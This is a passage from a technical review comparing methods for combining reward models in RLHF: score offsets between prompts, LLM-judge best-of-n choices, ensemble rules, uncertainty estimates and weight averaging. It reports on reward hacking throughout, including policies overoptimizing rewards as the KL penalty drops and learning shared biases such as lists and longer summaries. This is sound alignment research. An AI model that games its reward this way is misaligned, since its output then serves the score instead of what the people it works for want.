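Reward models' levels also vary in ways that human ratings do not. A useful measure is the between-prompt share of variance,

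σ_B² / (σ_B² + σ_W²),

where σ_B² is the variance of the prompts' average levels and σ_W² is the variance among responses to the same prompt. On HelpSteer2's validation prompts, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski estimated this share at 34% to 64% for the six reward models and −1% for the human ratings. (The estimate corrects for sampling noise, so it can fall slightly below zero.) On HelpSteer, the shares were 45% to 65% for 18 models and 26% for the ratings.

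Taken at face value, the HelpSteer2 result means that between a third and two thirds of the variation in scores doesn't correspond to variation in people's judgements. Some of it is clearly bias. On single-turn prompts, 17 models all gave lower average scores to responses to the longer half of prompts than to the shorter half, by up to 0.39 standard deviations. The human ratings differed by only 0.05, which is compatible with no difference.

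However, the human ratings may understate real differences between prompts, because HelpSteer2's annotators saw both responses to a prompt and may have rated each partly by contrast with the other. HelpSteer's annotators rated responses independently. In the HelpSteer2 training data, the ratings of the two responses to a prompt correlate at −0.08. Rating by contrast would produce a negative correlation, but so could the way the responses were paired. The two datasets also differ in their raters and in the language models that wrote the responses, so the cause is uncertain.

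A more direct check is whether a model's level on one set of responses predicts people's ratings of other responses to the same prompt. Using separate responses matters because a model and a rater who both recognise a good answer will agree about its prompt's average even if neither has a stable level for the prompt. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski split each prompt's responses in half and correlated the averages across prompts:

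| Data | Model's scores with human ratings | Human ratings with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.22 to 0.31 | 0.38 |
| HelpSteer2 | −0.08 to 0.08 | −0.10 |
| Reddit replies, judged by votes | 0.00 to 0.09 | 0.54 |

On HelpSteer, the models predicted the level of unseen responses nearly as well as other human ratings did. HelpSteer2 had no stable human level to predict. Reddit had one, but the models almost completely failed to predict it, perhaps because votes depend on how many people see a post as well as on the quality of the replies.

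The HelpSteer models also needed the prompt to get the level right. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski replaced every prompt with the same instruction, responses to the same original prompt still got similar scores, probably because they resembled each other. But the correlation between the models' average scores and the average ratings, calculated on the same responses, fell to between −0.03 and 0.15, from between 0.40 and 0.58 with the original prompts.

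These results show when a partly informative level is worth keeping. Suppose that human levels have a standard deviation of σ_H across prompts, and that a model's levels, converted to the same units, have a standard deviation of σ_M and a correlation of ρ with the human ones. Giving every prompt the same level has a mean squared error of σ_H². Using the model's level, with its overall mean corrected, has an error of

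σ_M² + σ_H² − 2ρσ_Mσ_H,

which is smaller if σ_M < 2ρσ_H. With a correlation of 0.5, the model's level helps as long as it varies less than the human level does. If the human level does not vary at all, any variation in the model's level is an error.

The data partly support this. Subtracting the scores of the other responses to the same prompt lowered the correlation between scores and ratings for all six models on HelpSteer, but raised it slightly for four of the six on HelpSteer2. Even there, it did not improve the average rating of the best-scoring 30% of responses for any model. Each HelpSteer2 prompt has only two responses, so the baseline subtracted was a single noisy score.

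### Good levels and poor choices

A reward model or judge can also get the level roughly right and still be poor at choosing between answers to the same prompt. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, analysed GPT-5's scores, from 0 to 100, for four responses to each of 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts. Across all responses, the scores correlated at 0.47 with the dataset's quality labels, but within prompts the correlation was only 0.27. Choosing the highest-scoring response achieved just 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect selection would have achieved.

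Landesberg explains the gap by splitting each score into the prompt's average and a deviation from it. Differences between prompts made up 74% of the variance in GPT-5's scores and 81% of the variance in the labels. The overall correlation is then

r = r_B √(0.74 × 0.81) + r_W √(0.26 × 0.19),

where r_B is the correlation between prompt averages and r_W is the correlation within prompts. With r_W = 0.27, the second term contributes only 0.06, so 0.41 of the overall 0.47 comes from differences between prompts. This implies that r_B is about 0.53. Best-of-n selection cannot use any of that agreement.

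Five other judges, tested on a sample of 500 prompts, showed the same pattern to different degrees:

| Judge | Overall correlation | Correlation within prompts | Share of possible improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

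Converting the scores to the labels' scale with an increasing function raised the overall correlation by about 23% on average. It did not improve the choices, because an increasing function cannot reverse the order of two responses.

GPT-5's choices were weak partly because its scores were coarse. It used only about 20 different values and gave both responses the same score in about two thirds of comparisons. In a separate test on 7,000 pairs, asking it directly which response was better raised the share of possible improvement it achieved from 21% to 61%. These judges are not Bradley-Terry models, so Landesberg's results are of little use for explaining where a reward model's offset comes from. But they show that a high correlation over a mixed pool is poor evidence that a model can rank answers to one prompt.

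### Whether two models choose the same level

All these studies test one model at a time. An ensemble that takes the minimum or median needs its members' levels to agree, and they may not agree even if each is informative. If two models' levels each have a correlation of 0.5 with the human level, their correlation with each other can be anything from −0.5 to 1.

Two models can have large relative offsets even when their levels are highly correlated. Suppose each model's level has a standard deviation of 1 across prompts, and the two levels have a correlation of 0.8. The difference between them then has a standard deviation of √(1 + 1 − 1.6), or about 0.63. If half of each model's variance lies between prompts, as is typical in the Poolwise experiments, its scores within a prompt also have a standard deviation of 1. The relative offset would then often decide which model's score is the minimum.

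The available measurements of disagreement do not isolate the offset. *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* (2024) compares ten reward models' scores for the same response. The median variance was above 3.81 on every dataset, which is a standard deviation of almost 2 points, even though the models shared most of their network. This variance mixes relative offsets with disagreements about particular responses. The paper also measures the variance of the difference between the preferred and rejected responses' scores, from which the offset cancels. Combining the measurements would separate the two sources. If V₁ and V₂ are the variances of the two responses' scores across models, and V_d is the variance of their difference, then

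(V₁ + V₂ − V_d) / 2

is the covariance between the two scores across models. If the models' errors on the two responses are otherwise independent, this covariance is the variance of their relative offsets.

Methods that treat disagreement as uncertainty often leave out this shared component. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025), for example, assumes that errors on different responses are independent. An offset violates this assumption because it shifts the scores of all responses to a prompt together.

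Reward models built on the same pretrained network may have similar offsets, since they start with the same learned representation of text. Eisenstein and colleagues found that models from different pretraining runs agreed much less on how scores ranked, but rankings can differ because of how the models score the responses as well as because of the offset.

A direct test would score the same responses with several reward models, some sharing a pretrained network and some not. It would need at least four responses per prompt, with independent human ratings. After converting the scores to a common unit, a researcher would average each model's scores for each prompt and correlate these averages between models, using separate halves of the responses as in the HelpSteer comparison. The researcher would also correlate the models' averages with the human averages. Finally, the researcher would measure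 the differences between models in points, because the minimum depends on their size.

If the models agreed with one another and with people, a developer could use raw scores for both ensembles and pooled selection. If they agreed only with one another, perhaps because they all marked down answers to long prompts, the minimum would still work but pooled selection would inherit their bias. If each tracked the human level but with large errors of its own, the developer could align the models without discarding what they knew about the level. Let mₖ(x) be model k's average score for a shared set of references, and m̄(x) the average of these values over the models. Replacing each score with

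rₖ(x, y) − mₖ(x) + m̄(x)

removes the relative offsets, apart from errors in the references' scores, and keeps the models' average level for use across prompts.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski have scored the same HelpSteer responses with 18 models and plan to release the scores, so the first version of this test may not need new data.

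## What combining reward models gains

A developer who averages reward models doesn't need to align their offsets, because offsets cancel in a mean. Alignment is therefore worth doing only if the rules that need it, such as the minimum and the median, outperform the mean. Experiments on human preference data from 2023 suggest that they seldom do, but experiments with artificial labels from the same year favour the cautious rules.

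### Five models against one

Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five copies of T5, a Google language model, from scratch at each of three sizes, each with a different random seed. They fine-tuned every copy five times per task, which produced the 25 reward models described in the first section. They built two kinds of ensemble from these models. A pretraining ensemble combines five models from different pretraining runs, and a fine-tuning ensemble combines five models from the same pretraining run.

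Each ensemble then picked the best of 64 summaries or 32 assistant answers. The table shows the percentage of picks that a larger T5 reward model scored above a response from the initial policy.

| Reward model | Summaries, 220 million parameters | Summaries, 770 million | Summaries, 3 billion | Answers, 220 million | Answers, 770 million | Answers, 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 68.5 | 79.2 | 85.3 | 72.7 | 75.9 | 77.9 |
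| Fine-tuning ensemble, mean | 70.0 | 81.4 | 87.3 | 74.1 | 77.6 | 80.5 |
| Pretraining ensemble, mean | 72.1 | 85.0 | 90.0 | 75.2 | 79.2 | 81.6 |
| Pretraining ensemble, mean minus standard deviation | 73.1 | 84.7 | 89.5 | 74.8 | 77.9 | 79.7 |
| Pretraining ensemble, median | 71.5 | 84.6 | 88.9 | 74.9 | 78.4 | 79.8 |
| Pretraining ensemble, minimum | 72.7 | 84.1 | 88.3 | 74.1 | 77.6 | 79.2 |

The mean of a pretraining ensemble scores highest in five of the six columns, where the minimum trails it by 0.9 to 2.4 points. In the sixth, for the smallest summarisation models, the minimum and the mean minus the standard deviation both score slightly higher than the mean. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the variance between models may be a bigger problem in that case.

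Whether the reward models shared a pretraining run mattered more than the rule used to combine them. With 3-billion-parameter summarisation models, averaging five models from one run added 2.0 points to the single model's win rate, and averaging five from different runs added 4.7. Models from the same run tend to overrate the same responses. When one of these models was used to select the best of 64 summaries, it scored its selections 2.21 points higher than random summaries. The gain was 1.96 points when scored by other models from the same run and 1.68 when scored by models from different runs. Each gain is a difference between scores from the same model, so any constant offset in that model's scores cancels. Scoring with other models from the same run therefore revealed 0.25 points of overrating, about half of the 0.53 points revealed by models from different runs.

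The judge in the table was trained on the same human votes as the models it judged, so it may share their mistakes. Eisenstein and colleagues also used a large PaLM 2 model, which was not trained on those votes, to compare the responses produced with the 3-billion-parameter reward models. Single reward models did significantly worse than ensembles on both tasks. Pretraining ensembles did significantly better than fine-tuning ensembles on summaries, but not on assistant answers.

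Reinforcement learning exploits a reward model's errors more heavily. With the smallest summarisation models, the average score that the larger T5 model gave the policy's summaries rose and then fell as the KL penalty was reduced, which is a sign of reward hacking. With a single reward model, the average rose from −0.97 to −0.40 and then fell to −1.78. With the mean of a pretraining ensemble, it rose from −0.96 to −0.34 and fell only to −0.82. With 3-billion-parameter models, the average was still rising at the lowest penalty, where it reached 1.73 for a single model and 2.37 for the ensemble. Combining the ensemble's scores by their median, or by their mean minus their standard deviation, gave a final average within 0.07 points of the one from the mean.

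### Where caution helped

The cautious rules did better in Coste and colleagues' *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They used a 7-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of human annotators and treated its scores as the truth. They used this model to pick the better of two responses to each of 46,000 prompts, then trained ensembles of five much smaller models on those choices. In one version of the data, they reversed 25% of the choices at random to imitate disagreement between people.

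When used to select the best of up to 12,500 responses, 44-million-parameter reward models combined by the mean, the minimum or the variance penalty reached higher final gold scores than single models. The gain was about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy ones. These percentages depend on the gold model's zero point. A rise from 1 to 1.75 is 75%, but if every score were 10 points higher, the same rise would be 7%. With noisy labels, the gold score eventually fell under the mean as the number of candidates grew, but not under the minimum or the variance penalty.

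In PPO without a KL penalty, the two cautious rules reduced reward hacking but did not stop it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 stopped it without noticeably reducing performance. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which significantly limited the policy's performance. An ensemble of four reward models did noticeably better than one of three, but adding a fifth helped little.

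*Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, which also used a gold model for evaluation, found that one network with three output layers led to gold scores similar to those from an ensemble of three separate reward models. The single network needed only one pass through the training data, whereas each separate model had three.

Several differences in design could explain why Coste and colleagues found more use for caution than Eisenstein and colleagues did:

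- Selecting from 12,500 responses allows a KL divergence of up to 8.4, compared with 3.2 for 64 responses. A larger pool is more likely to contain a response that one member wildly overrates, and the minimum protects against exactly this.
- The models with 44 million parameters were smaller than any in the T5 experiments, where caution helped only at the smallest size.
- Labels reversed at random have no pattern that all the members could learn, so much of the resulting error differs from member to member. People's mistakes often do have a pattern, such as a weakness for longer answers.
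- The gold model's own faults count as the truth. If it likes lists too much, an ensemble that learns to like lists has made no error by this measure.

The experiments differ in all these ways at once, so they don't show which difference matters most. The last two differences are reasons to expect ensembles to help less when real people supply the votes.

### The comparison that is missing

None of these experiments changes only the offset correction and measures the effect on the ensemble's performance. Eisenstein and colleagues always applied their penalty on the sum of each pair's rewards, so taking the minimum may have done worse than taking the mean either because the minimum is a poor way to combine rewards or because the penalty aligned the models' rewards badly on new prompts.

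Coste and colleagues' formulas for the minimum and the variance penalty do not correct for offsets on each prompt, but the rules still worked. This is indirect evidence that the members' offsets differed only modestly. If they had differed widely, the minimum would have relied on one member for each prompt, and the results should have resembled a single model's. But these members started from the same pretrained network and learned from identical data. Offsets may well differ more between models from different pretraining runs or developers.

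The missing experiment would be easy to run for best-of-n selection. A researcher could score one fixed set of candidates with five finished models, then apply each combining rule twice, once to the raw scores and once after subtracting each model's score for a shared reference response. Human judges would compare the picks where the two versions differed. The correction cannot change which candidate the mean picks, so the mean provides a check on the method. Testing the penalty on the sum of each pair's scores would require new training runs with and without the penalty. Eisenstein and colleagues have released their 15 pretrained models, so a researcher could start from those.

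The case for alignment would be strong if correction made the minimum clearly better than the mean. If it only made the minimum as good as the mean, a developer with several estimates of the same quality could skip alignment and keep using the mean.

### Disagreement as a measure of uncertainty

Developers also use an ensemble to find out when its scores are unreliable. If the members disagree about a response, the developer can penalise it or send it to a human. But Afrin and Shihab's decomposition showed that the spread between members' raw scores also includes their relative offsets.

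In the earlier example, three models scored response A at 2, −1 and 1.5, a standard deviation of 1.31. Adding 10 to the first model's scores and subtracting 10 from the third's raised the standard deviation to 8.47, although it changed nothing that the votes can measure. Two models can also give A the same score but disagree about whether A is better than B, as when one scores A and B at 1 and −1 and the other scores them at 1 and 3.

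Comparing the members' preferences avoids this problem. In the three-model example, the members give A an 88%, 12% and 82% chance of beating B. The standard deviation of these probabilities is 0.35 whatever the offsets are. *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (Gleave and Irving, 2022) measures disagreement this way, so its results show how well an ensemble can measure its uncertainty when offsets have no effect.

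Gleave and Irving used an ensemble of reward models to choose 4,096 comparisons of summaries to learn from, out of about 93,000. At each step, the algorithm drew 16 comparisons at random and took the one on which the members disagreed most. This should beat random choice if disagreement shows where a model has most to learn, but they found no significant improvement.

In a second test, Gleave and Irving measured the errors directly. They trained one model on all the human votes, treated its probabilities as the truth, and then trained ensembles on labels sampled from those probabilities. The rank correlation between the members' disagreement and the ensemble's error was at most 0.36, and it rose somewhat with more members and larger models.

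They suspect that the ensemble members were too alike, since all started from one pretrained model and differed only in their final layers and the comparisons they had sampled. Christiano and colleagues had found that choosing comparisons by disagreement helped on about three quarters of their tasks, but their reward predictors, built for robots and Atari games, did not start from a shared language model. The advantage of pretraining ensembles in the T5 experiments also fits this explanation, though those experiments tested selection and training, not the measurement of uncertainty.

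More recent evidence is still mixed. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) finds that existing methods of estimating uncertainty make reward models more reliable to varying degrees, but not consistently across datasets and metrics. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares several such methods on base models with up to 32 billion parameters, but it tests ensembles only on models with up to 4 billion because they need more computation.

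Changes in raw disagreement can be informative even when its level is not. The offsets depend only on the prompts and stay fixed while the policy trains, so if the mix of prompts stays the same, growth in the average variance must come from the responses. Coste and colleagues found that when a policy trained on the mean reward with noisy labels, the variance between members grew to about 2.5 times its initial value. Under a variance penalty, it grew by only about 20%. The growth suggests that the policy was moving towards text that some members overrate.

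Differences between people's opinions are another matter, because they would remain even if every reward model were perfect. Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DARC*, choose between responses by treating variation in how satisfied people would be as a risk. For scores R₁, …, Rₙ of one response, their risk premium is

mean(R) + (1/β) log mean(exp(−βR)),

where β > 0 sets the aversion to risk. The premium is zero if all the scores are equal and grows as they spread out. Zou and colleagues point out that adding one constant to all the scores leaves it unchanged, which suits reward models with an arbitrary zero.

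That protection does not cover adding a different constant to each model's rewards. Suppose three reward models agree perfectly except for offsets of 1, 0 and −1. With β = 1, the formula gives every response to the prompt a premium of 0.31. One version of the method excludes responses whose premium exceeds a limit. If the limit were 0.2, it would exclude every response and then fall back to considering all of them, so the limit would have no effect on this prompt.

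### Errors that every member shares

Correcting the offsets can make the members' scores comparable, but it cannot reveal a mistake they all share. Eisenstein and colleagues found several such mistakes by comparing the policy's output after reinforcement learning with the responses in the preference data. Lists made up about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected assistant answers in the data. After training, the share was roughly 50% for the ensemble and for three of its five members. Summaries doubled in length, and the passages copied from the source were about twice as long. When the goal was factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers, presumably because a vague summary contains less that could be wrong.

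The factual accuracy models were trained on labels for single examples rather than on comparisons, so their scores had no free offset. Ensembles still helped only slightly on that task. Eisenstein and colleagues think this is because every model rewarded the same simple strategy.

A short calculation shows why adding members does not help. Suppose model k's error on a response is s + eₖ, where s is the same for all models and has variance S, and the eₖ are independent with variance v. The mean of K models then has an error variance of

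S + v/K,

and the expected variance between the members is v(K − 1)/K. If S = v = 1, the error variance is 2 for a single model, 1.2 for five and 1.01 for a hundred. The shared part never shrinks, and it does not appear in the variance between members at all.

If every model overrates lists by 2 points, so do the mean, the median and the minimum, and the penalty for disagreement is zero. Subtracting the score of a reference response removes a shared error only if that score contains the same error. As with prompt-template bias, changing the zero point of the scale can't correct an error that raises some responses above others.

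Eisenstein and colleagues attribute the lack of disagreement to how far the policy moves from the reward models' training data. Ensembles can estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad responses in that data, but far from it all the members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction. Pretraining the members separately gave the most varied ensembles in these experiments but did not prevent these shared errors. A developer can look for them as Eisenstein and colleagues did, by comparing simple statistics of the policy's responses during training, such as length and the share that contain lists, with those of the preference data.

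### Averaging weights instead of scores

A developer can also merge several reward models into one network, so that no scores need combining. Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, did this by averaging the models' weights. They fine-tuned M reward models from a common pretrained language model, with slightly different settings and the data in different orders, then set each weight in the final network to the mean of the M corresponding weights:

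φ = (φ₁ + … + φ_M) / M.

Averaging the weights of these reward models works because fine-tuning moves them only a short way from their common starting point. In this region, the averaged network was at least as accurate as the separate models were on average. Averaging two unrelated networks would usually produce nonsense, because a network's output is not a linear function of its weights.

The result is close to averaging the scores. To see why, suppose that a model's score is ω · f, where f is a list of features and ω holds the output layer's weights, and that averaging two networks averages both ω and f. The mean of the two scores then exceeds the score of the averaged network by

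(ω₁ − ω₂) · (f₁ − f₂) / 4,

which is very small when the two models are similar.

Averaging reward models' weights gives slightly different results from averaging their scores, and the difference may be useful. In a simplified model with many training runs, Ramé and colleagues show that averaging scores makes a feature's influence proportional to p, the share of runs that learn it, while averaging weights makes it proportional to p². With weight averaging, a feature that 90% of runs learn has 81 times the influence of one that 10% learn, compared with 9 times for score averaging. Rare features are often accidents of one run, such as a way of memorising a wrong label. When Ramé and colleagues reversed 25% of the training labels, the weight-averaged network memorised fewer false labels than the score ensemble and was more accurate on new kinds of summary.

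A policy trained against a weight-averaged reward model won 79.4% of comparisons with a policy trained against a single model. Averaging the weights of two models also led to better policies than averaging their scores, and averaging the weights of six or ten models delayed reward hacking further. However, Ramé and colleagues tested score averaging with only two models, because larger ensembles needed too many computing resources, so the experiment does not show how the two methods compare with ten models. The language model that judged the comparisons had also produced the training labels, so the evaluation treated any errors in its preferences as correct, as with the gold models.

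The merged network has one offset for each prompt, like any other reward model, so there are no relative offsets to correct. A fixed threshold or a non-linear transform still needs an absolute zero. Merging leaves only one score, so the developer can no longer take the minimum of several scores or penalize disagreement between them, but the evidence on human preferences suggests that this is a small loss.

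The more serious restriction is that weight averaging requires models with a common starting point. It therefore can't use ensembles from different pretraining runs, which did best in the T5 experiments, or merge published models with different architectures. It also preserves shared errors, because a feature that every run learns (p = 1) keeps its full weight under either method, whether that feature is good reasoning or a preference for lists.

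### Combining published models

By 2026, developers could choose from many published reward models that differ in training data and purpose. Their mistakes might be less alike than those of models that differ only in random seed. But the published models also differ in quality, and a simple average gives a poor model as much weight as a good one.

The test of the log-sigmoid-centred transform by Zhang and colleagues was part of a larger comparison, which used three such models and two sets of human judgements, votes from Chatbot Arena and the PPE-P benchmark. These are the shares of comparisons, in per cent, in which each method picked the response that people preferred:

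| Method | Chatbot Arena votes | PPE-P |
|---|---|---|
| OffsetBias alone | 48.6 | 55.8 |
| ArmoRM alone | 54.6 | 55.1 |
| Skywork alone | 60.4 | 60.2 |
| Mean of the three standardised scores | 56.5 | 58.9 |
| Sum of log-sigmoid-centred scores | 56.6 | 59.5 |
| Skywork with a newly trained scoring layer | 66.8 | 61.2 |
| All three models, fused before scoring | 68.0 | 61.7 |

Both ways of combining scores did worse than the best single model. The offsets cannot explain the mean's worse result because they cancel, but different weights could have changed which options scored highest.

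Fusing the models did better. Zhang and colleagues trained a small network that takes the hidden states from which the three models score a response and computes one new score. They trained it on comparisons, so like a weight-averaged model it has a single offset for each prompt. Unlike weight averaging, fusing works with models of any architecture.

Most of the fused model's advantage came from the new training rather than from combining models. Zhang and colleagues trained the small network on Chatbot Arena votes, and did the same with a new scoring layer for Skywork alone. The fused model, which uses all three reward models, scored 1.2 points higher than that version of Skywork on Chatbot Arena and 0.5 points higher on PPE-P. Adding a fourth model, and then others, lowered accuracy on both. Zhang and colleagues have yet to test the fused model in best-of-n selection or reinforcement learning,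 where resistance to reward hacking would matter most.

Choosing members carefully also helped in image generation. *Follow-Your-Preference++* (2026) combines reward models to train systems that fill in missing parts of pictures. Removing a weak member improved the results, despite reducing the variety among members, and changing the members' weights significantly affected performance. The paper notes that its method of aligning the models' scales ignores differences in variance, so the members' influence may still be uneven.

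Another approach is to train one model on different kinds of data from the start. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, found that leading defences against reward hacking work poorly when the test data differ from the reward model's training data. They trained a single network on comparisons and on ratings of several separate qualities, with one output for each kind of data. Training on the ratings made the comparison output harder to exploit on unfamiliar data, and training on the comparisons improved the rating output enough for a 7-billion-parameter model to beat a 70-billion-parameter baseline. An ensemble whose members all learn from the same comparisons lacks a second kind of data that could correct a mistake they share.
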